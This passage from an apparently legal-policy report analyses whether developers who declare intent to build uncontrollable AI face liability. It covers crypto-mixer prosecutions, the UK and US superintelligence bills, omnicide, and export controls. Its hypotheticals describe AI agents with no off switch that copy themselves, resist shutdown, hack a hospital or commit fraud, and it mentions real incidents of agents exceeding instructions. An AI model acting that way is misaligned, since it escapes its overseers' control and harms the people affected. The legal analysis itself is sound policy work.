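The word "unlicensed" is misleading because prosecutors dropped their allegation that Storm had failed to register a business before the trial began. They relied instead on the part of the statute that forbids transmitting money known to come from crime. They also emphasised what the developers had kept control of, including the website through which most people reached the contracts.

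The prosecutors showed the jury a photograph of Storm in a T-shirt that combined the Tornado Cash logo with a washing machine. The defence could call the shirt a joke. A more serious dispute was over a chat message containing a question about how to cash out $600 million. Prosecutors had attributed the message to another Tornado Cash developer, but a journalist had written it and the developer had only forwarded it.

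Storm has asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla, who heard arguments in April 2026, to acquit him. Such a motion argues that the prosecution's evidence was legally insufficient, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*. Prosecutors want to retry him on the two counts the jury could not decide, and in August Failla moved the retrial to 26 April 2027 because his motion was still pending, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Regardless of the retrial, he faces sentencing on the guilty verdict unless she overturns it.

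The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm, warned the court that upholding the conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code other people later misuse. This overlooks that prosecutors must also prove the developer knew about the misuse. But that is easy to prove against the developer of a popular tool, who will nearly always learn that some criminals use it. The Supreme Court treated such knowledge very differently in *Cox*, a copyright case.

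The Justice Department has since moved towards the developers' position. In August 2025 a senior official, Matthew Galeotti, said that writing code "without ill-intent" was not a crime. He said that if software was truly decentralised, did nothing but automate transactions between users, and gave its developer no custody or control of users' assets, prosecutors would not bring new charges of the kind on which the jury convicted Storm. Crypto Valley Journal reports that members of both parties introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect developers from prosecution.

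A Dutch court had been much less sympathetic to Alexey Pertsev, another of the developers, convicting him of money laundering in May 2024 and sentencing him to five years and four months in prison. Pertsev had argued that he could not stop criminals from using the contracts. The judges replied that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do it. Pertsev appealed.

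The Dutch reasoning is more persuasive when the charge concerns the original release. A man who rolls a boulder down a hill can't defend himself by saying he couldn't stop it halfway. A developer's inability to stop the software may likewise excuse him from a later duty to intervene, but it doesn't excuse the release. The prosecution must still prove that he had the state of mind the offence requires when he released it.

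### The Samourai Wallet developers

Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill developed Samourai Wallet, which mixed bitcoin. Rodriguez described mixing in a private message as "money laundering for bitcoin". On a darknet forum, Hill recommended the service to someone looking for a way to clean dirty bitcoin. That person had more or less announced a plan to break the law, so Hill's encouragement is closer to classic inducement than anything in the public evidence against Storm.

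The two men had also kept more control than the Tornado Cash developers. Users held the keys to their own money, but Samourai ran the central server that coordinated the mixing. Both men pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to operate a money transmitting business that handled criminal proceeds, so no jury decided how much the server mattered. Prosecutors dropped a more serious charge of conspiracy to launder money. Rodriguez received five years in prison and Hill four.

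### Whether the pattern extends to AI

The successful cases against developers all began with something the law already prohibited, such as copying music, offering unregistered trades or transmitting stolen money. The developers' statements then connected them to the violation or undermined an excuse. None of these developers lost merely for making software they couldn't stop.

The inducement rule makes one person liable for a wrong that another person commits. It does not fit if the hypothetical small team's AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers by itself, because an AI is not a legal person. A prosecutor who charged the team directly would still have to prove the team's state of mind about the break-in, which the announcement does not show.

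The alternative in *Cox*, a service tailored to wrongdoing, doesn't help much either, because an agent without an off switch could earn money lawfully, for example by translating menus. An agent that could only break into computers would be tailored to wrongdoing.

Inducement would fit better if the team relied on other people. If its website told readers to install the agent secretly on their employers' computers, and some did, those readers could be breaking computer misuse laws, and the instructions would be evidence that the team meant them to. In England, the team might be prosecuted even if nobody followed the instructions. Part 2 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to do something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, with the required intention or belief, whether or not anyone commits the crime.

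Prosecutors and regulators could also look for an existing legal duty, as the CFTC did. If the agent earned its income by offering leveraged bets to the public, its makers might be liable for unregistered trading. But if it earned the same income from lawful translation work, it could be just as hard to stop, and the CFTC would have no reason to act.

The hypothetical essayist is less likely to be liable because they distribute nothing. The large company distributes powerful products, but it discourages dangerous uses with warnings, as Cox did with its subscribers.

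Control also matters for a different reason in cryptocurrency law. Financial regulation often applies to whoever holds other people's money, because that person can steal or lose it, so it makes some sense to treat a developer who cannot touch the money more leniently. With an AI agent, the developer's inability to intervene may be the main source of danger. If legislators copied the proposed protection for cryptocurrency developers into AI law unchanged, the small team could improve its legal position by making its agent harder to stop.

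Liability in these cases depends on an underlying wrong, which a law against building uncontrollable AI would create. Anyone who built such a system could then be the primary offender, and a developer who published a kit for building one, with instructions for removing the off switch, could be liable for encouraging the builder.

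## Bills that would make building uncontrollable AI a crime

The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate), both from September 2026, would create the offence that existing law lacks. Both define the forbidden system by its abilities, so a developer could break either law without saying anything about control. Public declarations of intent would still matter, mainly because the bills would let the authorities act on suspicion or punish an attempt.

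### The UK bill and its May draft

ControlAI published a draft of the UK bill in May 2026, written with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel introduced the bill in September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. An MP can introduce such a bill with little more than a title and publish the text later.

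In September, Pinsent Masons quoted a definition of superintelligence that differs from the one in the May draft by one word, "capability" instead of "capabilities", which is unlikely to matter. The firm also describes new offences, controls on precursors to superintelligence and a duty to seek a treaty, all of which are in the May draft. The clause numbers and wording below come from that draft.

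Sobel had earlier proposed amending another bill to let ministers shut down data centres as a last resort. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes the amendment's definition of superintelligence, which included the ability to "escape human oversight". Clause 3 of the May draft depends only on whether a system could overpower the authorities, and does not mention escape.

Prosecutors would find it hard to prove that an unfinished system had that much power, so the draft also restricts what it calls precursors. Clause 5 lists four precursor skills:

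- breaking into computers
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- obtaining money or credit
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons.

An AI has one of these skills only if it can exercise it "independently", meaning without meaningful human direction.

### Intentional and reckless development

Clause 7 makes it an offence to intentionally engage in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" a superintelligent system. These include any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. Under clause 13, an improvement is material if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in that particular system's ability.

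Under the draft, a prosecutor would not have to prove that the developer wanted to build a superintelligence. On a literal reading, a shopkeeper could go to prison for life for building an AI agent that finds customers, takes their money and rents its own servers, because the shopkeeper would have intentionally improved an AI's ability to obtain money. A defence lawyer could argue that running a shop doesn't qualify as a precursor skill, since the growth of such a skill must be a sign that superintelligence is near. But the draft requires the minister to list obtaining money as a precursor skill.

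The same clause covers developers who act with "reckless disregard" of the risk of developing a superintelligence. Clause 8 extends recklessness to some people who never noticed the risk. It also makes the risk easier to prove, by presuming a substantial risk whenever a developer's work is connected with a material improvement in a precursor skill.

The leading developers would struggle to avoid that presumption. The UK's AI minister told Parliament that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). At that rate, almost any new model from a leading company would be materially better at breaking into computers than the one before.

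A court judging recklessness would also have to consider whether the developer could have foreseen the risk, whether it ignored any warnings, and whether it took extra precautions. Only precautions meant to prevent a superintelligence would count, not those meant to manage one after it existed. The large company in the invented cases could therefore get no credit for building a stronger container.

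The company says it is building "superintelligence", but it could argue that it means a brilliant scientific assistant, not a system that could defeat the police. Its public admission that it may be unable to control the result makes that argument less convincing.

Clause 7(3) rules out some defences to the intentional offence. A developer could not escape conviction by showing that the work was meant to produce benefits, followed a voluntary code of practice, or was a sideline to other research. The clause doesn't apply to the reckless offence, for which a jury would have to consider what a reasonable person would have done. A company charged with recklessness could therefore still cite the medicines it hoped to develop.

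Clause 14 creates a separate offence of intentionally pursuing automated AI research. This means trying to get AI systems to do a substantial part of AI development, using aims or methods that no person has approved in advance at each important stage.

### Penalties and the defence for individuals

Clause 17 sets a maximum of life imprisonment for individuals. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if it carried on. The court would have to order the models, code and hardware involved to be forfeited and, normally, destroyed. Clause 18 applies the same penalties to automated AI research.

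Clause 20 contains a drafting error. It sets the fine for "an offence under section 13(7)", but the offence is in clause 13(9). Clause 13(7) requires the minister to keep an assessment up to date.

Under clause 22, an individual who takes part in another person's offence is treated as having committed it too. This could include an engineer whose employer is building a forbidden system. The engineer would have a defence only by showing all three of the following:

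1. They had no intention of taking part in activities that would or might amount to an offence.
2. They could not reasonably have known that they were doing so.
3. They took all reasonable steps to make sure that they were not.

Staff could lose this defence if their employer publicly declares its intent. An engineer on the small team could hardly claim not to know about a plan on the team's home page. A freelance accountant who never looked at the page might have a better claim, but would still have to show that they took all reasonable steps.

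English courts sometimes interpret this type of wording less strictly. In *R v Lambert* (2001), most of the judges thought that a drugs defendant who had to "prove" his ignorance needed only to produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution would then have to disprove it.

Clause 23 of the draft also requires the minister to set up a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution doesn't deter people from reporting unintended results. The scheme would protect only those who had taken prescribed precautions.

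### Inspections and stop orders

A declaration would matter most under clauses 25 and 26, because the Home Secretary could use them without proving anything beyond reasonable doubt.

Clause 25 allows an inspection if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that an offence "has been, is being, or is about to be committed". The small team's website would probably provide those grounds, since it promises an agent that pays for its own servers. Without a warrant, inspectors could enter business premises, copy records, test the AI and stop the developer from watching the tests. But they could not enter premises used mainly as a private home, so this power would not cover a founder working in his bedroom.

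Clause 26 would let the Home Secretary issue a *suspension notice* ordering a developer to stop an activity or stop using particular equipment. The Home Secretary would have to reasonably believe that the developer "has contravened, is contravening, or is likely to contravene" the law, and that carrying on would create a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence.

A declaration is good evidence that a developer will keep trying to build a superintelligence, because people who announce a plan and start work on it are fairly likely to continue. It is weaker evidence that the work contributes to one, because that depends on the technology. If a founder announced that the chatbot on his old laptop would overthrow the government, the Home Secretary might reasonably believe that he would keep trying, but not that he was contributing to a superintelligence.

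A minister could issue a suspension notice without the judge's approval that an injunction needs. The notice could last for any length of time, because the draft sets no maximum. The draft also creates no right of appeal, so a developer would have to ask the High Court to review the decision. Disobeying a notice without a reasonable excuse could lead to two years in prison.

The *emergency direction* in clause 29 depends on what a system can do, regardless of what anyone has said. The Home Secretary could issue one if a precursor skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to UK security, even if the developer had broken no rule. Each direction would expire after six months unless the Home Secretary reviewed it and gave Parliament reasons for renewing it.

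A declaration could also start the process. Clause 12 requires suppliers of computing power to report customers they know or suspect are using it for an offence. If an employee of the small team's server company read the announcement, the company might have to report the team. An inspection and a suspension notice could follow before prosecutors had decided whether they had a case.

### The government's response

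The government does not support the bill. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the Prime Minister on 11 September asking him to back it, as Stan reported. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was set for Friday 13 November. Backbench bills rarely become law without the government's help, because debating time on Fridays is short and a single MP can block an undebated bill by shouting "object". Sobel hoped at least to "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

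The day before Sobel introduced the bill, Narayan gave Parliament the government's view of the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had gone beyond their instructions. He said that all the incidents had happened during testing or development, and that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them.

This is a good argument for enforcing security standards, but it doesn't answer Sobel's main concern, a future system that could defeat the people monitoring it. Narayan acknowledged that AI could pose a significant risk to public safety if its abilities advanced faster than the techniques for controlling it.

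The government preferred narrower powers. In October it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies, test their systems and require them to run their own tests, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The clause could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

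That might well include the large company. It would probably not include the small team, even if its website is alarming, because power stations are unlikely to rely on its agent. Smith objected that Parliament would have little time to examine the clause. She also worried that regulation would delay British access to new models, citing research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK compared with the US.

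### The US bill

The US bill would ban superintelligence and any system that shows even one of six "precursor" characteristics. Del Schlangen writes in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill uses this term for any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a banned system, even for use inside their own company.

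According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, the definition of superintelligence also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. A company therefore could not avoid the ban by disabling a model's most dangerous abilities if an engineer could easily restore them.

Both intentional and reckless violations would be crimes. According to the sponsors' summary, individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", an informal name for dissolving a company. Anyone who attempts to violate or evade the ban would face the same penalties.

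A law against building uncontrollable AI would remove the main obstacle to charging a developer with attempt, because prosecutors would no longer have to show that the developer wanted anyone to die. If a company announced that it was building superintelligence and then began training a model for that purpose, it would have stated a criminal purpose and probably taken a substantial step towards it.

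The US bill would therefore make the large company's boast that it is building superintelligence more incriminating than its admission that it may lose control. Under present law, the admission is more damaging because it helps prove recklessness about harm. The Constitution forbids Congress to punish conduct that was lawful when it occurred, but prosecutors could use a boast made before the ban to help prove what the company was trying to do after the ban took effect.

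The bill's main stop order would pause advanced AI development for everyone, regardless of what they had declared, until a new cabinet-level department was running and had set safety rules. The department would then monitor the most advanced systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

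### Whether the US bill bans AI already in use

Schlangen's main criticism is that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursors, so by the sponsors' account the leading companies already have systems the bill would forbid.

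He also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. In an estimate published in November, METR found that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed since an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research and development. Lawyers could argue about whether that is "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

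Supporters could reply that the bill is meant to affect existing systems. Its sponsors want to pause advanced development, and the new department would have the power to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that some models could become lawful again after being modified.

That reply works better for the companies than for their customers. If a hospital keeps a copy of a freely available model on its own computers and the model turns out to be good at hacking, the hospital possesses a forbidden system. The hospital might not be reckless at first, but it could become reckless by keeping the model after reading about the problem. A grace period for handing in or modifying such models would help.

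Schlangen also objects that the bill targets systems for what they could do, before they have done any harm. This objection is weaker, since laws against possessing explosives also apply before any harm is done. The harder question is whether the listed abilities are dangerous enough to justify a ban.

### Casar's narrower proposal

In November Casar called for a ban on *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. According to Reason, he told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this subject would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republican support.

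A narrower bill would affect fewer people, but it would need a clear definition. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. The UK draft contains one possible definition. Its offence of automated AI research depends on whether a person approved the work in advance, so it would cover a company that left an AI to choose its own experiments for a month, but not an engineer who asks an AI to fix a specific bug.

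Such a ban would not cover the small team's agent unless the agent improved itself. An agent can pay its bills, copy itself and ignore its developers without becoming more intelligent.

Casar will have to introduce a new bill in any case, because S. 5493 expires with the current Congress in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, which gives a pared-down bill a better chance of a hearing and a vote. President Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of the votes in each house, which would require Republican support.

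### A crime of omnicide

*Omnicide* means killing everybody. Opponents of nuclear weapons used the word during the Cold War, but no treaty in force makes omnicide a separate crime. A new international crime of omnicide could be modeled on genocide and apply to people who intend to destroy humanity.

The crime of genocide is a poor fit for building uncontrollable AI, because the Genocide Convention of 1948 requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". Someone who wanted to kill every human being would not be targeting people because they belonged to such a group. Extermination, a crime against humanity, does not require hatred of any particular group, but it must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. That is difficult to show when a developer is still writing code.

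A crime of omnicide would close this gap for very few people. The small team wants an agent that nobody can stop, but it has not said it wants anybody dead. The large company hopes everyone will survive. Even some people who want machines to replace humanity could deny the necessary intent, because they may imagine that people will gradually stop having children. Only a declaration like "we are building this to kill everyone" would be decisive.

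In 2017, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed a wider crime called *postericide*. It would cover intentional or reckless conduct that is fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. A large AI company would face more legal risk under this version, since its own staff might have warned that the technology could kill everyone. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the company's work was capable of causing near extinction.

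The International Criminal Court would be an obvious place to try either crime, but it can try only individuals, not companies, and the US and China are not members. It can already punish attempts that involve a substantial step, so prosecutors might not have to wait for a catastrophe.

### Intent or capability

Offences defined by intent catch people who are trying to do something terrible, even if they are far from succeeding. They miss developers who would hate the result but are likely to cause it anyway. They also miss people who keep their intent quiet, so a law that punished only declared intent to build uncontrollable AI would encourage companies to stop talking about that intent and let them keep building.

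An intent-based offence would be most likely to wrongly punish people who exaggerate. A founder might promise investors an unstoppable agent when he has only a mediocre program for booking flights. Requiring a substantial step toward building an uncontrollable system would protect some of these people, but a boastful founder usually has some code and a server, which could be taken as such a step.

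Capability-based offences are harder for developers to evade by describing their systems differently. If a system can break into a bank, it doesn't matter whether its maker calls it a superintelligence or a helpful assistant. But someone has to measure the capability, which is also a difficulty for S. 2938, a Senate bill that would make evaluation a condition of deployment. A test may miss an ability, and a developer may not discover one until training is finished. It would be harsh to imprison someone for a result that neither they nor the government's experts expected.

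Offences of this type can also apply to people who are trying to make AI safer. A security company might train a model to break into its clients' computers so that the clients can fix the weaknesses. The model would have a precursor skill under the UK draft, and under clause 7(3) the company could not use the benefits of its work as a defence to the intentional offence.

The worst gap in a purely capability-based law is that it misses weak systems that nobody can stop. The small team's agent could spend years sending fraudulent invoices from rented servers without being anywhere near able to defeat an army. The UK draft would cover it only because the draft counts obtaining money as a precursor skill. If a charity gave the agent free servers, so that it never needed money, the draft might not apply, even though nobody could shut the agent down.

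A bill could instead target an agent's design by forbidding anyone to release an agent that can copy itself or obtain resources unless they keep a reliable way to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to prove a wish to harm anyone or measure how close the agent was to superintelligence. A declaration that the agent had no off switch would be strong evidence of the offence. The drafters would need an exception for harmless programs, and the rule would not deal with a powerful model that had an off switch but could disable it.

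### The three cases under the proposed laws

| Case | UK draft | US bill | Omnicide, if modelled on genocide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essayist | Probably no offence | Probably no offence | No offence without a call to kill |
| Small team | Probably an offence | Depends on the agent's abilities | No offence |
| Large company | Probably at least reckless | Probably at least an attempt | No offence |

Neither bill is aimed at the essayist, who builds nothing. But the US bill would also forbid funding a prohibited system, so the essayist could commit an offence by donating book royalties to a team that was building one. The essays would be evidence that the donation was deliberate. The Genocide Convention also punishes direct and public incitement, so a crime of omnicide modelled on it could apply to an essayist who openly called for everyone's death, though arguing that machines would make better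 use of the planet falls far short of that.

Under the US bill, the small team's liability would depend partly on the model it used. Small teams usually build agents on a model that a larger company has trained. If that model can hack into computers, the team could be deploying a forbidden system, but so could every business that uses the same model to answer customers' emails. The team's announcement would distinguish it from those businesses only if the announcement helped show that the team knew about the forbidden ability, which a promise to leave out the off switch doesn't do.

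The large company would face the most serious consequences under both bills, a considerable change from existing law. Its sincere wish to keep control would no longer help it much, because the bills would prohibit creating superintelligence at all. In the UK, that wish could still reduce the sentence if it had led the company to take steps to limit the risk.

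## Export controls that depend on intended use

Neither bill is in force, but under existing export law the legality of a sale can depend on what the buyer intends to do with the item. An *end-use control* requires a licence because of what the exporter knows about an item's intended use, even if most buyers would use the item harmlessly. A steel pump that a dairy could import without a licence may need one if the seller knows it is going to a nerve-gas factory.

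A developer's declaration of intent to build uncontrollable AI could therefore affect people other than the developer. A chip dealer who has read the small team's website knows what the team wants the chips for. Whether the dealer then needs a licence depends on whether the law restricts that use.

### The licensing steps

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most commercial goods, software and technology of American origin, and some foreign products made with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers them. An exporter has to answer four questions:

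1. Do the regulations cover the item at all?
2. Does the government's control list require a licence to send this type of item to this country?
3. Is the buyer on a list of restricted parties?
4. Does the exporter know that the item is going to a use that part 744 of the regulations restricts?

A seller of ordinary office computers would usually need no licence under the first three questions, but the fourth can require one. The nuclear control, which Chan Robles' *Title 15* reproduces in an older version, covers "any item subject to the EAR", so it can apply to office computers. If it does, the seller must apply to the bureau, which can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Wilfully exporting without a required licence can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

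### What counts as knowledge

The regulations define knowledge more broadly than the Model Penal Code does for results, where the Code requires practical certainty. Export Law Blog quotes the definition as including "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". The bureau can infer that awareness if the exporter consciously disregarded or wilfully avoided facts. In 2004 it proposed adding what a reasonable person would have known, but the definition still has no such test, so carelessness is not enough.

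The words "future occurrence" matter for AI because they mean an exporter can "know" about a future use if it is aware that the use is highly probable. Wilful blindness, by contrast, generally concerns an existing fact.

In *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks exporters to look for "red flags", signs that something is wrong with an order, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. An exporter who sees a red flag must make inquiries, and should hold back or consult the bureau if the answers don't resolve the doubt. Without a red flag, the exporter can generally rely on what the customer says. But exporters must not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to stop customers from discussing their plans.

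The small team's web announcement could give its chip dealer, cloud provider and AI model supplier knowledge of its purpose, but only if somebody at each company read it or deliberately avoided reading it. If only a junior salesperson had seen it, lawyers could argue about whether the company knew. Export Law Blog points out that the definition of knowledge doesn't settle whether a company knows everything that each of its employees knows.

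### The uses that need a licence

The introduction to part 744, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, lists the restricted uses and users. They include:

- nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and missiles
- nuclear propulsion for ships
- military and military-intelligence uses in certain countries
- some supercomputers and semiconductor manufacturing.

In November 2026 the bureau added a control on data centres that serve companies from certain countries. None of these rules treats loss of control over AI as a restricted use, so a dealer who was certain that the small team was building an agent nobody could stop would not need a licence on that ground.

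The announcement would trigger an end-use control if it included a restricted purpose. For example, if the team wrote that its AI would design a nerve agent for use as a weapon, a supplier who read this would need a licence for anything it exported for the project. The same rule would apply if the AI were obedient and had an off switch.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has come closest to this subject in its guidance on training AI models, the *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025). The guidance concerns models trained for organisations headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The bureau warns that a supplier may need a licence if it knows the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning covers exporting chips to a cloud company for such training,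 transferring chips already abroad, and any service by an American that may assist the training.

The law firm Miller & Chevalier observed that the statement puts cloud companies on notice about these customers, which may make it easier for the bureau to say that a company knew. A similar warning about developers who want uncontrollable AI would not have the same effect, because suppliers would know more about their customers but still not know of any restricted use.

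### Notices and the letter to Anthropic

The government can also impose a licence requirement by sending an exporter an "is informed" letter, whether or not the exporter knows how the item will be used. Under the military-intelligence rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security can send one if it sees an "unacceptable risk" that somebody will use an item for military intelligence in one of the listed countries. The exporter must stop the export even if the goods are already on their way.

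On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent such a letter to Anthropic, ordering it to block foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

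The dispute was about hacking rather than loss of control. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government seemed worried about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Miller reported on 30 June in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) that the department had lifted the restrictions after a review.

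The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department relied on the military-intelligence rule, which concerns particular countries, but restricted foreign nationals of every country. The department did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It was also unclear whether Anthropic exported anything by answering a foreign national's question, because the user never received the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work. The government could argue that a rival can train a copy by asking a model enough questions, a process called distillation. But the bureau had said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

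The government would face a similar difficulty if it sent a notice to the small team's suppliers, because it would have to connect the order to a restricted use. A supplier might obey anyway, as Anthropic did. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so a supplier that went to court would have fewer arguments.

The Entity List would fit the small team better. It names foreign parties that suppliers may need a licence to deal with. The bureau and other agencies can list a foreign party if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it is involved, or likely to become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. They don't have to show that it broke any rule. In 2021 they listed the Israeli company NSO Group for supplying spyware to foreign governments.

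Officials could plausibly argue that an agent designed to have no off switch and to spread across the world's servers is contrary to those interests, and cite the team's announcement as one of the specific facts. They would also want evidence that the team could build it. The list is for foreign parties, so it would not help with a team in California.

### Chips, weights and remote access in December 2026

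The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until 19 November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

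Exporters still need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, much of the Middle East and some other countries. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt in those five countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A January 2026 rule relaxed the bureau's policy on licence applications for some chips bound for China.

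Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November rule removed the separate entry for model weights from the control list. The regulations can still cover unpublished weights as technology, so a company would need a licence to send them abroad if it knew the recipient would use them to develop a biological weapon. It would not need one merely because the recipient wanted to remove the model's off switch.

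*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. The interim final rule, issued in November, keeps much of that position and instead controls the chips supplied to data centres. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

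The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed and precision, which is about the total for 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the control also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. This is an end-use control in the full sense, since the same chips may or may not need a licence depending on what the exporter knows. But it also depends on where the customer is based, so it would not apply to a British team that declared on its website that it intended to build uncontrollable AI.

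In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which, according to Rozenshtein, would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. The bill would not add loss of control to the restricted uses.

### Published technology and open weights

Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes published technology and software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting on an open website counts as publication, except for some encryption software and files for 3D-printing guns. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have relied on this exclusion. The defence seems weak for Fable, since the public could use the model but not download it.

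The exclusion fits open weights, which anyone can download, much better. A developer who posted weights without restricting people from sharing them would generally need no licence, however dangerous the model. The exclusion probably would not cover weights released only to people who promised not to share them. Even the AI Diffusion Rule did not control published weights.

End-use controls apply only to items the export regulations cover, so publication removes those controls as well. The small team would need a licence to email its agent's weights to a foreign laboratory that it knew was designing a biological weapon. If the team had already posted the weights online, the laboratory could download them. An American who then helped the laboratory use them could still break the separate rule against supporting weapons programmes.

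Export controls can stop applying to a model once its weights are published. This is awkward for uncontrollable AI, because a developer can withdraw a model from one customer but not from everyone who has downloaded it. A US appeals court similarly held that sanctions law did not reach the Tornado Cash contracts that no one could control. A rule against publishing weights would have to survive a free speech challenge.

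### The EU's version

Article 4 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) also covers items that are not on a control list if they are intended for certain uses. These uses are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods that were exported without permission. Loss of control over AI is not one of these uses either.

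The European procedure leaves more of the decision to the authorities than the American one. An American exporter who knows of a restricted use needs a licence immediately. A European exporter who knows of one must notify the national authority, which decides whether to require an authorisation. The authority can also act first by informing the exporter that the items may be intended for such a use. Member states may extend the duty to exporters who only have grounds to suspect a restricted use.

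Article 9 might fill the gap. It lets a member state prohibit the export of unlisted dual-use items, or require an authorisation, for reasons of public security. A government could argue that self-copying agents with no off switch threaten public security without claiming that they are weapons. The 2021 regulation has never applied in Great Britain, because the EU adopted it after the Brexit transition period had ended. Great Britain kept the EU's earlier regulation, whose end-use controls also concern weapons and military uses.

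### The small team orders chips

Suppose the small team is in Britain and orders 20 advanced AI chips from a dealer in California after publishing its announcement. The dealer's compliance officer reads the website and learns that the team wants to build an agent nobody can stop. The regulations cover the chips, but the control list requires no licence for Britain, and the team is not on a restricted list. The officer also finds no restriction on the team's intended use in part 744. The dealer may lawfully ship the chips, though it can refuse the order because it dislikes the plan.

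Small changes to the facts give a different answer:

| Change to the order | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The team is in Malaysia | Yes | Destination |
| The website says the agent will design a nerve agent as a weapon | Yes | Restricted use |
| The team orders 1,000 H100 chips and will rent 800 to a Chinese company | Yes | Remote access |
| The US government has put the team on the Entity List | Usually | Restricted buyer |
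| The website adds that the agent will resist shutdown | No | Not a restricted use |

The announcement might even help the order go through. According to Cassidy Levy's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, the bureau's red flags include a buyer with no apparent legitimate need for large-scale computing chips. A four-person company that ordered hundreds of them without explanation would look like a front for someone else. But if its website described an agent that needed a lot of computing power, that would explain the order to the dealer, and building the agent is lawful.

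An American team could also face a civil penalty if its agent copied itself onto a server in Cuba. Exporters need a licence to send Cuba almost any software that the regulations cover, and the government can penalise an unlicensed export without proving that the exporter knew about it. The team could argue that the agent had chosen the destination, but the government would reply that the team had built it to move without permission and had said so on its website. The team would have a better defence if it had already published the code.

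## Weapons and dual-use research rules

Under the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, as under end-use export controls, the same item can be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. Lawyers call this test the *general purpose criterion*. For example, a clinic may use tiny amounts of botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest poisons known, to treat muscle spasms, but an army may not load it into a shell.

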